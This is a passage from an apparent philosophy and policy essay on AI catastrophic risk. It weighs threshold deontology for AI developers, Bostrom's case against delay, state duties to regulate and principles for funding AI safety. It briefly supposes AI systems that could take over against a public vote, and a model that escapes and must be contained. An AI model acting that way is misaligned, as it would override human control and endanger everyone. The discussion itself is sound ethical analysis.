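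Cook says that the police wronged the man in the wheelchair by using him to make it permissible to use someone else. An AI company would do something similar if it sped up the race and then pointed to the danger from its rivals to justify its own model. Danger that a company has helped to create should not count towards its threshold.

### When both the harm and the good are uncertain

Unlike the police, who know how many hostages they can save, an AI company has only probabilities. For such cases, Ryazanov and colleagues define an expected ratio, which is the expected number of people an act would save divided by the expected number it would kill. If everyone alive is in danger either way, the number of people cancels out and the ratio depends only on the probabilities.

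Suppose T is 100 and there is a 15% chance that a pandemic or some other disaster will kill everyone. A company believes its model would cut this chance to 5%, a reduction of ten percentage points, but would itself have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The ratio is exactly 100, so the company may go ahead. The table shows what happens if the company's estimates change slightly.

| Risk the model adds | Risk the model removes | Ratio | Verdict if T is 100 |
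|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 10 points | 100 | Permissible |
| 0.12% | 10 points | 83 | Wrong |
| 0.10% | 8 points | 80 | Wrong |
| 0.08% | 8 points | 100 | Permissible |

Nobody can tell a risk of 0.10% from one of 0.12%. If the company's estimate of its own risk could be ten times too high or too low, the true ratio might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, so the rule gives a clear answer only when a case is far from the threshold.

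In the second row, the model would on average kill 9.6 million people and prevent 800 million deaths, improving everyone's chance of survival. A T of 100 may suit the case of the terrorist's mother, who gains nothing from her torture, but it seems too high when everyone the act endangers also benefits. Lowering T would not make the line easier to identify. If T were 3, a company that removed six points of risk could add 2 points but not 2.1. The careful company in the earlier example, which removed eight points and added six, would still fail because its ratio is only 1.3.

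Multiplying by probabilities can also make the rule far too permissive. With T at 1,000, it would let someone kill a man for a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people, because that chance saves 8,000 lives on average. Threshold deontologists therefore need to add that the harm to be averted must be reasonably likely as well as enormous. Ordinary judgments may also be more complicated than the formula. Ryazanov and colleagues found that people followed the expected ratio closely when the killing was uncertain, but departed from expected value when the rescue was uncertain.

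Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks that deontologists should not multiply harms by their probabilities. That suits someone trying to maximize some value, but deontologists care about what kind of act a person performs. In his example, a driver could deliver food to a famine sooner by crossing farmland where children play, but he would not be able to see them from his truck. In July, when the children are on vacation, he must not cross, even though people may starve. In September, when their parents strictly keep them out of the fields because of the harvest, he must cross. Tenenbaum thinks the probability of hitting a child matters because it changes what the driver is doing.

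On this view, a company with good evidence that its model is safe is like the driver in September, while a company that sees a serious chance of killing everyone is like the driver in July. This fits how people think about drivers, but it does not say where to draw the line between the two cases. *Duty and Doubt* tries to build a deontological theory of decisions under doubt, and says that deontologists have offered no systematic account of them.

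### Emergencies that justify building and emergencies that justify stopping

A government can also appeal to high stakes, often more easily. Ordering a company to stop a training run takes away money and freedom but normally kills nobody, so on a sliding scale, less must be at stake to justify it. Suppose the order costs the company and its customers $100 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, that equals 10,000 deaths. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would prevent 80 million deaths on average, or 8,000 times as many.

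The calculation changes if the government has to use violence. Bombing a data center in another country would kill people and might start a war, so the threshold for killing would apply. Even peaceful limits can go wrong. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to secret or military programs, or enforcing the pause might create a totalitarian state. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended.

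A remote chance of averting extinction is too weak a reason to imprison people or to endanger them. A government should therefore have to show that its limits are likely to work, just as a developer should have to show that its model is likely to prevent the disaster the developer describes.

### The case that delay kills

Bostrom's main argument favors the developers. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. A superintelligence that people could control might cure most of what now kills them.

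In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once instead. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

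Bostrom's longer model allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. They would wait about eight months if the risk started at 20%, and a little over nine years if it started at 50%. The model favors launching early if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

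In Bostrom's analysis, the best wait is usually longer for people who care less about the distant future or about each extra year of life. But he still finds that long delays make sense only in special circumstances. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

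The model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future generations matter too and the delay makes extinction less likely. On LessWrong, a critic of the paper complained that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as if it showed that faster was better. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the acceleration he took Bostrom to be defending "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

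Bostrom's patient chooses the surgery but, as with Nanda's surgery example, the people whom AI puts at risk have not consented. The threshold rule is meant for a developer that acts without consent, and the risk it permits depends on what counts as averting harm. At a risk of *x*, each person has a probability *x* of losing 40 years and a probability 1 − *x* of gaining 1,360. If every extra year counts as harm averted, a T of 100 permits a risk of up to 25%. If AI adds only 20 years, the same T permits about 0.5%.

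Alexander describes the threshold as depending especially on the horrible consequences averted, as opposed to "merely making people quite well off". A child's death from cancer is certainly horrible, but it is much less clear that someone who dies at 90 instead of 1,400 has suffered a harm whose prevention could justify killing others. According to Cook, Samantha Brennan goes further, holding that trivial benefits do not count at all, so preventing minor headaches could never justify a murder, however many there were. Cook thinks such benefits count a little, but probably never enough. On either view, a developer would have to rely on the early deaths it expects to prevent, not on small benefits such as slightly quicker emails, even for a billion people.

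### Whether blocking a cure does harm

A company that abandons research on a cancer drug is like a scientist who retires a year before she would have found one. Cancer kills the patients, and the company at most allows their deaths. Patients who die at 50 suffer a harm that the company might have prevented, while people who would have lived for centuries had the research continued miss a benefit. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation does something worse, because she has taken responsibility for her patient.

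A government that forbids the research does more than decline to help. Some defenders of faster AI compare such a government to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head until the patient dies. Most people would say the gunman killed the patient, and McMahan's test gives the same result, because the gunman stopped help that somebody else was providing. Similarly, if a government banned a safe and effective drug to protect a rival manufacturer, it would be hard to say that it had only allowed the resulting deaths.

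But the surgeon in this comparison endangers only the patient. Tenenbaum's truck in July is a closer parallel to a dangerous training run. If the police stop it from crossing the fields, hungry people may die, but the police will not have killed them. They will only have kept the driver off a route he had no right to use. Similarly, the patients' need for a cure does not give them a right to one that endangers everybody else.

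Whether blocking AI counts as doing harm therefore depends on whether the developer was entitled to go ahead. We can't settle that by calling a ban a killing, because the entitlement depends largely on how dangerous the model is. If the danger is negligible, a government that bans the model is acting much like the gunman and needs an extremely good reason. If the model has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the government is preventing a harm and allowing the deaths that the model might have prevented. Those deaths still count against the ban, so a long pause that made AI hardly any safer would be wrong.

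Treating both building and blocking as doing harm would have the strange result that a company could be acting wrongly, yet nobody would be allowed to stop it. With T at 100, the company could go ahead only if its model saved 100 times as many people as it killed, and a government could stop it only if the ban saved 100 times as many as the delay killed. In most cases neither could show this.

### Who decides that the threshold has been reached

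In the worked example, lowering the model's estimated risk from 0.12% to 0.10% made the model permissible. A company that makes its own estimate has billions of dollars at stake in such adjustments. Its managers can reach a lower estimate without lying, by choosing the more hopeful of two reasonable assumptions several times in a row. They may also decide for everyone what the benefits are worth, for example by applying their own Faust parameter, or judge for themselves how reckless their rivals would be without them.

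AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that the danger comes from the moral beliefs of people at AI companies. According to the essay, many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize the total well-being of all sentient beings and so might favor replacing humans with happier and more numerous AI systems. The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. It concludes that a small group should not be allowed to "gamble the future of human civilization".

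The essay concedes that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse extinction, but warns that they might accept some risk of it for the sake of an enormous amount of AI happiness. For example, they might release AI systems that could take over, even if the public had voted to keep humans in control, because they believed the systems would make better decisions. The essay cites Critch's estimate and several thinkers' published remarks, but no case of an employee doing anything like this.

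Threshold deontology, which permits harming people when enough is at stake, might permit harming them to create trillions of happy AI minds. If the happiness of those future minds counts, the benefit of creating them could exceed any finite threshold. The threshold protects people only if the happiness of beings who might never exist does not count towards it, which is a further reason to count only harms averted.

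Defenders of faster development can reply that their case does not depend on the well-being of machines. Bostrom's 2026 paper sets aside the moral status of digital minds and counts human extinction as a disaster for everyone alive. Some of these defenders say they reject utilitarian sums over future beings altogether, because such sums make the eight billion people alive today seem negligible. They say the charge of sacrificing humans to a theory applies instead to people who would let today's patients die for the sake of the distant future.

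They can also say that the people who want delay are not impartial. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, and Bostrom says the same of the poor. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may have reason to wait a few more decades, and the wait may never end. Officials may gain power from controlling AI, just as company managers may gain what Bostrom calls "glory, profit, influence" from building it.

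This reply answers the charge that only utilitarians would want to hurry, but not the charge of self-licensing. A manager with ordinary moral views has the same financial reason to conclude that the threshold has been reached. The essay's remedy, that the government should eventually block utilitarian influence within AI companies, has a similar problem, because a government that wants more powerful weapons is not a neutral judge either.

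A company's bias towards launching too soon is more dangerous than a government's bias towards waiting too long, because a premature launch may leave nobody to correct the mistake. A government that waits too long can change its mind, though people will have died in the meantime and Bostrom is right that some pauses could become permanent. Whoever decides should therefore fix the threshold and the method of estimating the risk before a particular model is ready, when it is harder to adjust them to get the desired answer. The estimates should come from people whose income does not depend on the result, and patients who are running out of time should have a chance to challenge the estimates.

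## What people and governments who did not build AI owe

If a developer will not stop a project that is too dangerous to justify, someone else may have to stop it. But under the argument against AI companies, outsiders owe little, whether they are individuals or governments, because they only allow the harm.

### Easy rescue and the freedom to choose

An adult who passes a child drowning in a pond must wade in, even if it ruins a good pair of shoes. Almost everyone accepts this duty of easy rescue. The philosopher Peter Singer used the example to argue that people in rich countries must give away far more than they do. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) distinguishes two versions of Singer's principle. The stronger version requires people to give until giving more would leave them worse off than the people they help. The weaker lets them stop when giving more would mean sacrificing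 something morally important.

Most defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing accept the duty to the child but reject both versions of the principle. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that, on this view, people have generous leeway to decide what to do with their lives. They must help only when the sacrifice is small enough and the need is very serious.

People also have some choice about whom to help. Finley calls a duty discretionary if there is more than one way to fulfil it. For example, someone who owes help to the badly off can work in a shelter or give to Oxfam. If the duty to reduce catastrophic risk is part of a discretionary duty to help others, a dentist who gives $5,000 to a malaria charity does nothing wrong by leaving AI safety to other donors.

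Philosophers disagree about whether donors may choose a less effective option. On the invented figures used earlier, $5,000 for AI safety would save four lives on average, while the same gift to a malaria charity might save one. Donors who choose the malaria charity can reply that their estimate is based on much better evidence.

A weak duty can still be binding. Suppose a retired engineer receives an email by mistake, showing that an AI company has hidden a failed safety test. Forwarding it to a regulator would take five minutes and ruin none of the engineer's personal projects. If the company's training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the email has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping the run, forwarding it would save 80,000 lives on average. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, forwarding it would save 80.

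Having given to Oxfam this year would not excuse the engineer from helping. When only one person has the evidence, helping is no longer optional, because nobody else can do the job. Most people are never in this position. The dentist is one of millions who could give money, so it is much harder to say that the dentist owes any particular gift.

### Whether a government may stand by

Woollard bases the permission to allow harm on people's ownership of their bodies and goods. The dentist might refuse to give up a kidney on those grounds. A government has no body, and it holds its money and powers to use them for the public, so it cannot refuse to protect people on the grounds that its inspectors are its own.

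The best reply is that a government acts for citizens who do have bodies and goods. If it took half of everyone's income to pay for AI safety, it would be imposing on those citizens, who could appeal to Woollard's argument. The government may therefore refuse very costly measures on their behalf. This permission does not cover cheap measures, and licensing a handful of companies would cost each citizen very little in taxes. The larger drawback might be slower medical progress, but then the government has to compare the lives at stake on each side, which is different from claiming a right to stand by.

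Governments have also made it harder for people to protect themselves. The police would arrest residents who broke into a nearby data center to cut its power, even if the residents thought it was about to end the world. There are good reasons to forbid such break-ins, since private groups would make bad regulators. But a government that forbids people to deal with a threat themselves takes on a responsibility to deal with it for them, which a bystander would not have.

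Governments, like lifeguards, have a duty to protect people but cannot save everyone. A health ministry may have to choose between cancer screening and safer roads. Governments also differ in what they can do about AI. The United States can stop a training run in California, while Kenya can only press for a treaty or restrict sales at home. But no government may ignore a grave danger just because it would rather do something else, as a private person such as a dentist may.

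### The legal case for a duty to regulate

International law already gives states some strict positive duties. According to *Positive Obligations under Human Rights Law*, lawyers now accept Henry Shue's 1980 proposal that every right needs both negative and positive duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that these duties require states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

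One argument that states must regulate AI starts from the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before they act against serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental law, but treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also use it, and on this argument it is now a general principle of international law. The argument also relies on the right to life, which forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats from companies or nature. If states have to take precautions against uncertain threats to life, and AI may be such a threat, they have to regulate it.

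| Source of law | What it contributes | Difficulty in applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | It concerns the environment |
| Seabed Disputes Chamber, advisory opinion (2011) | States must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" | It concerns contractors whom states sponsor |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights, advisory opinion (2017) | States must take precautions and can be responsible for damage abroad | It concerns environmental damage |
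| UN Human Rights Committee, General Comment 36 (2019) | States must guard against foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies | It endorses precaution only for environmental threats |
| European Court of Human Rights, several judgments | States must regulate dangerous activities, such as a waste site or a reservoir | The dangers were local and familiar |

The European judgments are the most specific about what a state must do, requiring rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of a dangerous activity. The threat also need not be immediate. In a case against Australia, the Human Rights Committee considered rising seas that might endanger islanders in 10 to 15 years.

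Governments would struggle to call the danger from AI unforeseeable when developers themselves have published warnings. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he asked the countries that host AI development to agree on what the technology must never do.

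The weakest step is the claim that precaution has become a general principle. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. Others think it permits states to regulate without requiring them to. Druzin and colleagues would also like to put the burden of proving safety on developers, but they concede that this reading lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

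In right-to-life cases about whether the police should have protected a particular person, the European Court looks for a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. In another case, the neighbors of a Swiss nuclear power station lost because they had not shown that renewing its license put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. People who complained about a training run might lose for the same reason. Druzin and colleagues answer that such a strict test would make human rights law useless against large but uncertain threats, and that the Court has been less strict about dangerous activities. Their answer is reasonable, but no court has yet applied it to AI.

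Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, has expressed views that complicate both sides' arguments. He has said that waiting until the last minute to protect life would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". But he has also warned against relying too much on courts and expert bodies to stretch existing treaties, and against overloading human rights norms that states created for other purposes.

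Enforcement would be even harder. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly. The United States has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, but declared that its courts cannot apply the treaty without further legislation. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues also leave open what form regulation should take, so a government could pass a weak law and say it had done its duty.

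The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous the criticism that precaution forbids everything, since banning a technology has dangers too. But he makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That exception supports Druzin and colleagues' argument, though a government would still have to choose the least costly effective measures and consider the patients whom a delay might harm.

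Even if a court rejected the legal argument, the moral one would remain. A government has no private life to protect by refusing to act, so its positive duty to reduce a serious risk to its people isn't weak when it can do so with little sacrifice.

### Outsiders who may not be outside

Some outsiders may have a negative duty. Thomas Pogge made the best-known argument of this kind in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He argued that citizens of rich countries not only fail to help the poor abroad but also, through their governments, uphold international rules that keep people poor. One such rule lets a dictator who has seized power sell the country's oil and borrow money in its name. Pogge thinks the people who uphold such rules are harming the poor if the rules foreseeably cause severe poverty that other feasible rules would avoid. They can make up for their part by working for reform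 or protecting the victims.

The argument applies to AI because governments actively support developers. They enforce developers' contracts, protect their data centers, and use company law to limit what shareholders can lose if a model causes a disaster. If these rules foreseeably allow companies to endanger everyone, and a licensing system would prevent it, the citizens who uphold the rules seem to share in imposing the risk.

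Critics such as Alan Patten object that Pogge defines harm too broadly. If people count as harmed whenever they are worse off than they would be under just rules, then failing to create a helpful institution harms them, and little distinction remains between negative and positive duties. The objection has force here because a law against burglary protects AI companies along with other businesses, and supporting it hardly endangers the world. Pogge's argument is more convincing when a rule specifically favors dangerous AI, for example by shielding developers from lawsuits over catastrophes.

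Voters can help to pass a rule that shields AI companies, even if their candidate won by a million votes. Finley borrows this argument from Alvin Goldman, who compares votes to forces on a moving object. Each vote for the winner pushes towards the result, even if fewer votes would have been enough. But voters are to blame only if they also had a fair opportunity to do better. A voter who supported a candidate because of a promise to shield AI companies has little excuse, unlike one who never heard of the promise or whose only alternative had made the same promise.

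Taxpayers may help pay for AI. Many American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. If an exemption cost a state $1 billion a year and the state had five million taxpayers, each would in effect contribute $200, almost as much as a yearly chatbot subscription. Unlike subscribers, who can cancel, taxpayers may go to prison if they stop paying. The officials who granted the exemption bear most of the responsibility, and they could have made it conditional on safety tests. A government that subsidizes frontier AI is no longer an outsider, because it supplies some of the means to build it.

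Pension savers may own part of an AI developer without knowing it. Anyone whose fund holds shares in Alphabet, for example, owns a tiny part of Google DeepMind. The fund usually bought those shares from another investor, so the company received none of the money, and if the fund sold them, somebody else would buy them. The savers' ownership matters mainly because shares carry votes, which the fund's managers normally cast for them. A saver can ask the fund to vote for independent testing, and a large pension fund has much more influence than a single saver.

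Woollard notes that Barry and Øverland distinguish the responsibilities people have because they can help from those they have because they contributed to the harm. Voters and savers can have both, so the dentist may owe a little more than someone with no vote and no pension. But the dentist's contribution is so small and indirect that the extra duty is mostly to support better rules, which Pogge also recommends.

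Someone who rejects Pogge's argument could turn to John Rawls, who thought everyone has a natural duty to help create just institutions where none exist. Rawls limited this duty to what people can do without too much burden on themselves, so in practice it would require about as much as the duty of easy rescue. Valentini argues in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* that Rawls's duty cannot settle what individuals owe when institutions are unjust or missing. The simpler reason for the dentist to write to a legislator is that it is little trouble and might help prevent something terrible.

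### When developers do not do their part

Suppose ten children are drowning, ten adults are on the shore, and each adult could easily save all ten children. If everyone helps, each adult has to save only one. But nine adults walk away. Must the tenth adult save one child or all ten?

Liam Murphy defends the view that people owe only their fair share, which is what they would have to do if everybody helped. Suppose that 20 countries should each spend $1 billion a year on defenses against dangerous AI, but ten spend nothing. On Murphy's view, the other ten still owe only $1 billion each. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, possibly including the pond case.

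In *Taking up the slack*, the political philosopher Miller (2013) considers people who share responsibility for preventing a harm, where each knows their fair share and some refuse to do it. Suppose several adults should each save a child, but all except one walk away. Kugelberg and Stemplowska report Miller's view that those who leave remain responsible for the children they should have saved. Nobody would be to blame if fallen trees had blocked their way, but they chose to leave, and Miller thinks it wrong to make the person who stayed bear the burden of that choice. He accepts that this person may have a humanitarian obligation to save the other children, but denies that it is a duty of justice. The distinction matters for governments because they can more easily justify taxing people to meet duties of justice than to perform acts of humanity.

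Zofia Stemplowska argues that people must do the shares others leave undone when someone is in dire need and the burden is reasonable. She finds two faults in Murphy's view. The adults may arrive at different times, so there is no obvious moment at which to fix their shares. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the others have nothing left to do, so what people owe already depends on what others have done. Against Miller, Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that we do not normally refuse to help victims because a wrongdoer is responsible for their injuries. If five people catch rabies because someone set a rabid dog on them, and five others catch it from a dog they came across by chance, all ten should have an equal chance of treatment.

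A blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), adds that it is also unfair to the people in need if they suffer because of others' failings, and that they would suffer much more than the helpers. This argument seems decisive when the choice is between doing twice one's share and letting a catastrophe happen.

AI differs from the pond because the developers are more like someone who pushed the children in than like bystanders who failed to help. If everyone met every duty, no children would be in the water, so an outsider whose share is what they would owe in that case would owe nothing. It would be absurd for a passer-by to leave a child to drown for that reason. Murphy can avoid this result by applying his principle only to duties to help, but outsiders would then owe at least their share of a rescue that someone else's wrongdoing made necessary.

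Those who take up the slack do not have to do everything. Finley thinks what each rescuer owes depends on their abilities, the size of the need, the burden they can reasonably bear, and how much others will do. The dentist cannot repair an unsafe model and need not go bankrupt trying to pay for repairs. A government can require repairs, so it must take on much more of the work the developers left unfinished.

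Other governments can fail in their duties too. In 2013, after hundreds of migrants had drowned near Lampedusa, Italy began a naval rescue program that helped to save about 200,000 people in a year. It then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Finley thinks that countries that leave rescues to others wrong both the people they fail to rescue and the rescuers. But a country may choose which rescues to support. If Britain pays to test AI models for everyone, it has a complaint against a rich country that does nothing, but perhaps not against one that spends its full share on preventing pandemics.

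The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that a duty to do what others have left undone would tempt people to leave more undone. A developer that expected the government to pay for safety might well spend less on it. The remedy is to charge the developer for what the government spends. Anja Karnein separates what rescuers owe the victims from the rescuers' relationship to those who shirked. Finley agrees with her that the unfairness to rescuers does not reduce their duty to step in, but should count when deciding how much the shirkers must pay them.

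Under American law, the government can clean up a toxic waste site and then sue the companies responsible to recover the cost. Similarly, if a developer refused to contain an escaped model and the government spent $2 billion doing it, the people in danger would have had a claim to the government's protection, and the government would have a claim against the developer for the $2 billion. The government's claim against the developer does not weaken the people's claim to protection. The government must act before it knows whether it will get the money back, and if the developer goes bankrupt, the government bears the loss.

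## Who should pay for AI safety

A government that has contained an escaped model knows whom to charge. Most safety spending is harder to assign, because it comes before anything has gone wrong and much of it protects people from many developers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* distinguishes who should do such work from who should pay for it. For example, a government institute may be the best body to test AI models even if developers ought to pay for the tests.

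### Three principles from climate ethics

Philosophers who write about global warming have developed three principles for sharing its costs that can also be applied to AI. The contributor-pays principle, usually called "polluter pays", holds that those who create a harm or risk should bear the cost of preventing or repairing it. Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* compares it to the rule that children must clean up their own mess. The rule discourages people from making messes, but Shue thinks its fairness matters at least as much. Someone who breaks a thing and expects another person to deal with it treats that person as a servant.

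Shue would apply the rule even to factory owners who could not have known that their smoke was warming the planet. He thinks it would be unfair to punish them with double damages, but fair to charge them for the damage itself. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, finds this too harsh. He would charge people who had a good excuse for their ignorance only if they had gained from the harmful activity, and for no more than they gained.

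AI developers can hardly use that excuse, since they have published warnings about their own products. The main difficulty is measurement. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody has a similar unit for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Still, the rough order of who should pay most is clear. Developers would pay the most, and suppliers would pay less, since Barry and Øverland rank enabling harm below doing it. Customers would pay very little. A government would owe something if it had subsidized developers, and donors would owe nothing unless they had also invested in AI companies.

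Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gain from a dangerous activity should pay in proportion to their gain. Chip makers and their shareholders would owe a lot, and so would customers as a group. Governments would owe something for the taxes they collect from AI companies. A foundation funded by AI shares would owe more than one funded by oil shares.

The main objection to making beneficiaries pay is that people can gain from something without having done anything wrong, and may still be poor afterwards. A village clinic that uses a cheap model to read scans might gain more, relative to its budget, than any shareholder. Some beneficiaries have also paid already. Shue argues that poor countries mostly had to buy the medicines and technologies that rich countries developed. Similarly, a subscriber who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gains only what it is worth to them above $20.

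The ability-to-pay principle is that those with the most should pay the most, usually at a higher rate. Shue explains why a flat rate can be unfair. If everyone gives up a third of their income, a person with $9,000 a year keeps $6,000, but a person with $900 keeps only $600 and may need $750 to survive. Under this principle, the money for AI safety would come mainly from the governments of rich countries, highly profitable chip makers and billionaire donors. Most customers would pay through their taxes, if at all, and a developer still losing money might pay little.

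Critics of the ability-to-pay principle object that it ignores who caused the problem. Caney replies that when nobody at fault can pay, the cost must fall on someone blameless, whether the victims or others, and the rich can bear it most easily. This is a good reply for climate change, where many of the people who burned coal are dead, but it is weaker for AI because the leading developers are still in business.

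### When safety spending is a gift

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the criticism that the ability-to-pay principle assumes the wealthy have a positive duty to help. The contributor-pays principle doesn't need this assumption, because it can start from the duty not to harm. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing will therefore expect contributors to bear much higher costs than people who are merely rich.

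The doctrine also affects which spending counts as generous. A developer that pays to keep its own models from killing people is meeting its negative duty, as a factory owner does by filtering the factory's waste. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on safeguards for its next model and $20 million on research that every developer can use. It can count only the $20 million towards its share of a common fund, though it may describe all of the spending as support for AI safety. The dentist who gives $5,000 to the same research is making a gift, or at most fulfilling a weak duty to help.

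The company may owe even the $20 million, although its duty not to harm does not by itself require it to pay for protection against other developers' models. Shue thinks that people who have had costs imposed on them without their consent may demand that those who imposed the costs carry extra burdens later, at least enough to make up for the unfair advantage. If a government has to build defenses against pathogens that existing models could help to design, the developers of those models have imposed that cost on the public, whether or not an attack ever comes. But paying it back would not entitle them to impose new risks.

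### Who pays now

Philanthropy is the easiest part of AI safety funding to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders, whose total expected giving for 2026 is more than three times what they gave in 2025. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

Britain publishes a budget for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), set out plans for the institute up to 2030. A year later, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an increase equal to two years of the planned budget. The increase is part of a package of about £600 million, and Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, reports that the largest part will go to defenses against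 biological threats. Developers have also made some contributions, including one described in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| Source of the money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funders, 2025 | About $570 million | Grants by the funders Manifund lists, some of them estimated |
| Philanthropic funders, 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Plans and best guesses, with some money counted twice; $1 billion of it covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
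| British government | £60 million a year (about $80 million) | The AI Security Institute's planned budget from 2026 to 2030, before the increase |
| British government, October 2026 | £120 million (about $161 million) | Additional money for the institute |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) | Support for the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the institute |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million (about $267 million) | Credits for using their models in biosecurity work |
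| Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents |

The last two rows are help in kind, which probably costs the companies less than the stated value because serving one more request usually costs a developer less than it charges. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than an hour and a half of its revenue at the late-November rate. The philanthropic total for 2026 includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

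Developers also employ their own safety researchers, but there is no standard way to count what they spend on safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company that spent $1 billion on this could call all, half or none of it safety spending. An honest figure would help outsiders judge how careful a developer is. It would be less useful for judging whether the developer had paid its share of the common costs, because much of the money would go towards making its own models safe.

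### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on who was responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts rated the responsibility of seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), and only for risks they knew about.

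Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did a group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert rated this group above the companies because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public". People affected by AI mostly had ratings of 2 or 3, though the experts considered them and the users of AI the most vulnerable. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. However, the study counted financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

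The experts agreed most about who had primary responsibility and least about who had a moderate amount. Suppliers' responsibility is particularly unclear. Saeri and colleagues rate infrastructure providers' responsibility as comparatively low in one passage and moderate to high in another, and their category combined providers of computing power with providers of data. Saeri and colleagues think the disagreement is largely about values, because better evidence would not settle how much blame belongs to someone far back in a supply chain.

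These ratings support charging developers and governments more than the public, but they do not support any one of the three principles over the others. The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a developer might get a 5 because it creates the risk, and a government because it has the power to reduce it. The experts were not asked how to divide the cost, so two ratings of 5 do not mean that each side should pay half. The participants may also have been more worried about AI than other experts, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

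### Dividing a $10 billion bill

Suppose the world decided to spend $10 billion a year on shared safety work, such as open research, independent testing and defenses against engineered pathogens. Developers would separately pay for the safeguards on their own models. Suppose also that developers create 75% of the risk, receive 15% of the benefits and have 5% of the ability to pay. These figures and those for the other groups are invented.

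Each principle alone gives a result that is hard to accept, so Caney combines two of them. He argues that people should pay for the climate change they cause, unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy should cover the remaining costs, which come from emitters who have died, natural changes in the climate, and emissions that poor people cannot do without. Those who became wealthy through injustice should pay more than other wealthy people.

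AI safety has rough equivalents. Some developers will go bankrupt or be out of reach in other countries. Defenses against engineered pathogens also protect people from natural ones, which no developer created. And some contributors, like the village clinic, cannot afford to pay. Suppose these cases account for $4 billion of the $10 billion bill. Under a mixed rule, contributors would share the other $6 billion according to the risk they create, and everyone would share the $4 billion according to ability to pay. Developers would owe 75% of the $6 billion and 5% of the $4 billion, or $4.7 billion in total.

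| Who pays ($ billion a year) | Contributor pays | Beneficiary pays | Ability to pay | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
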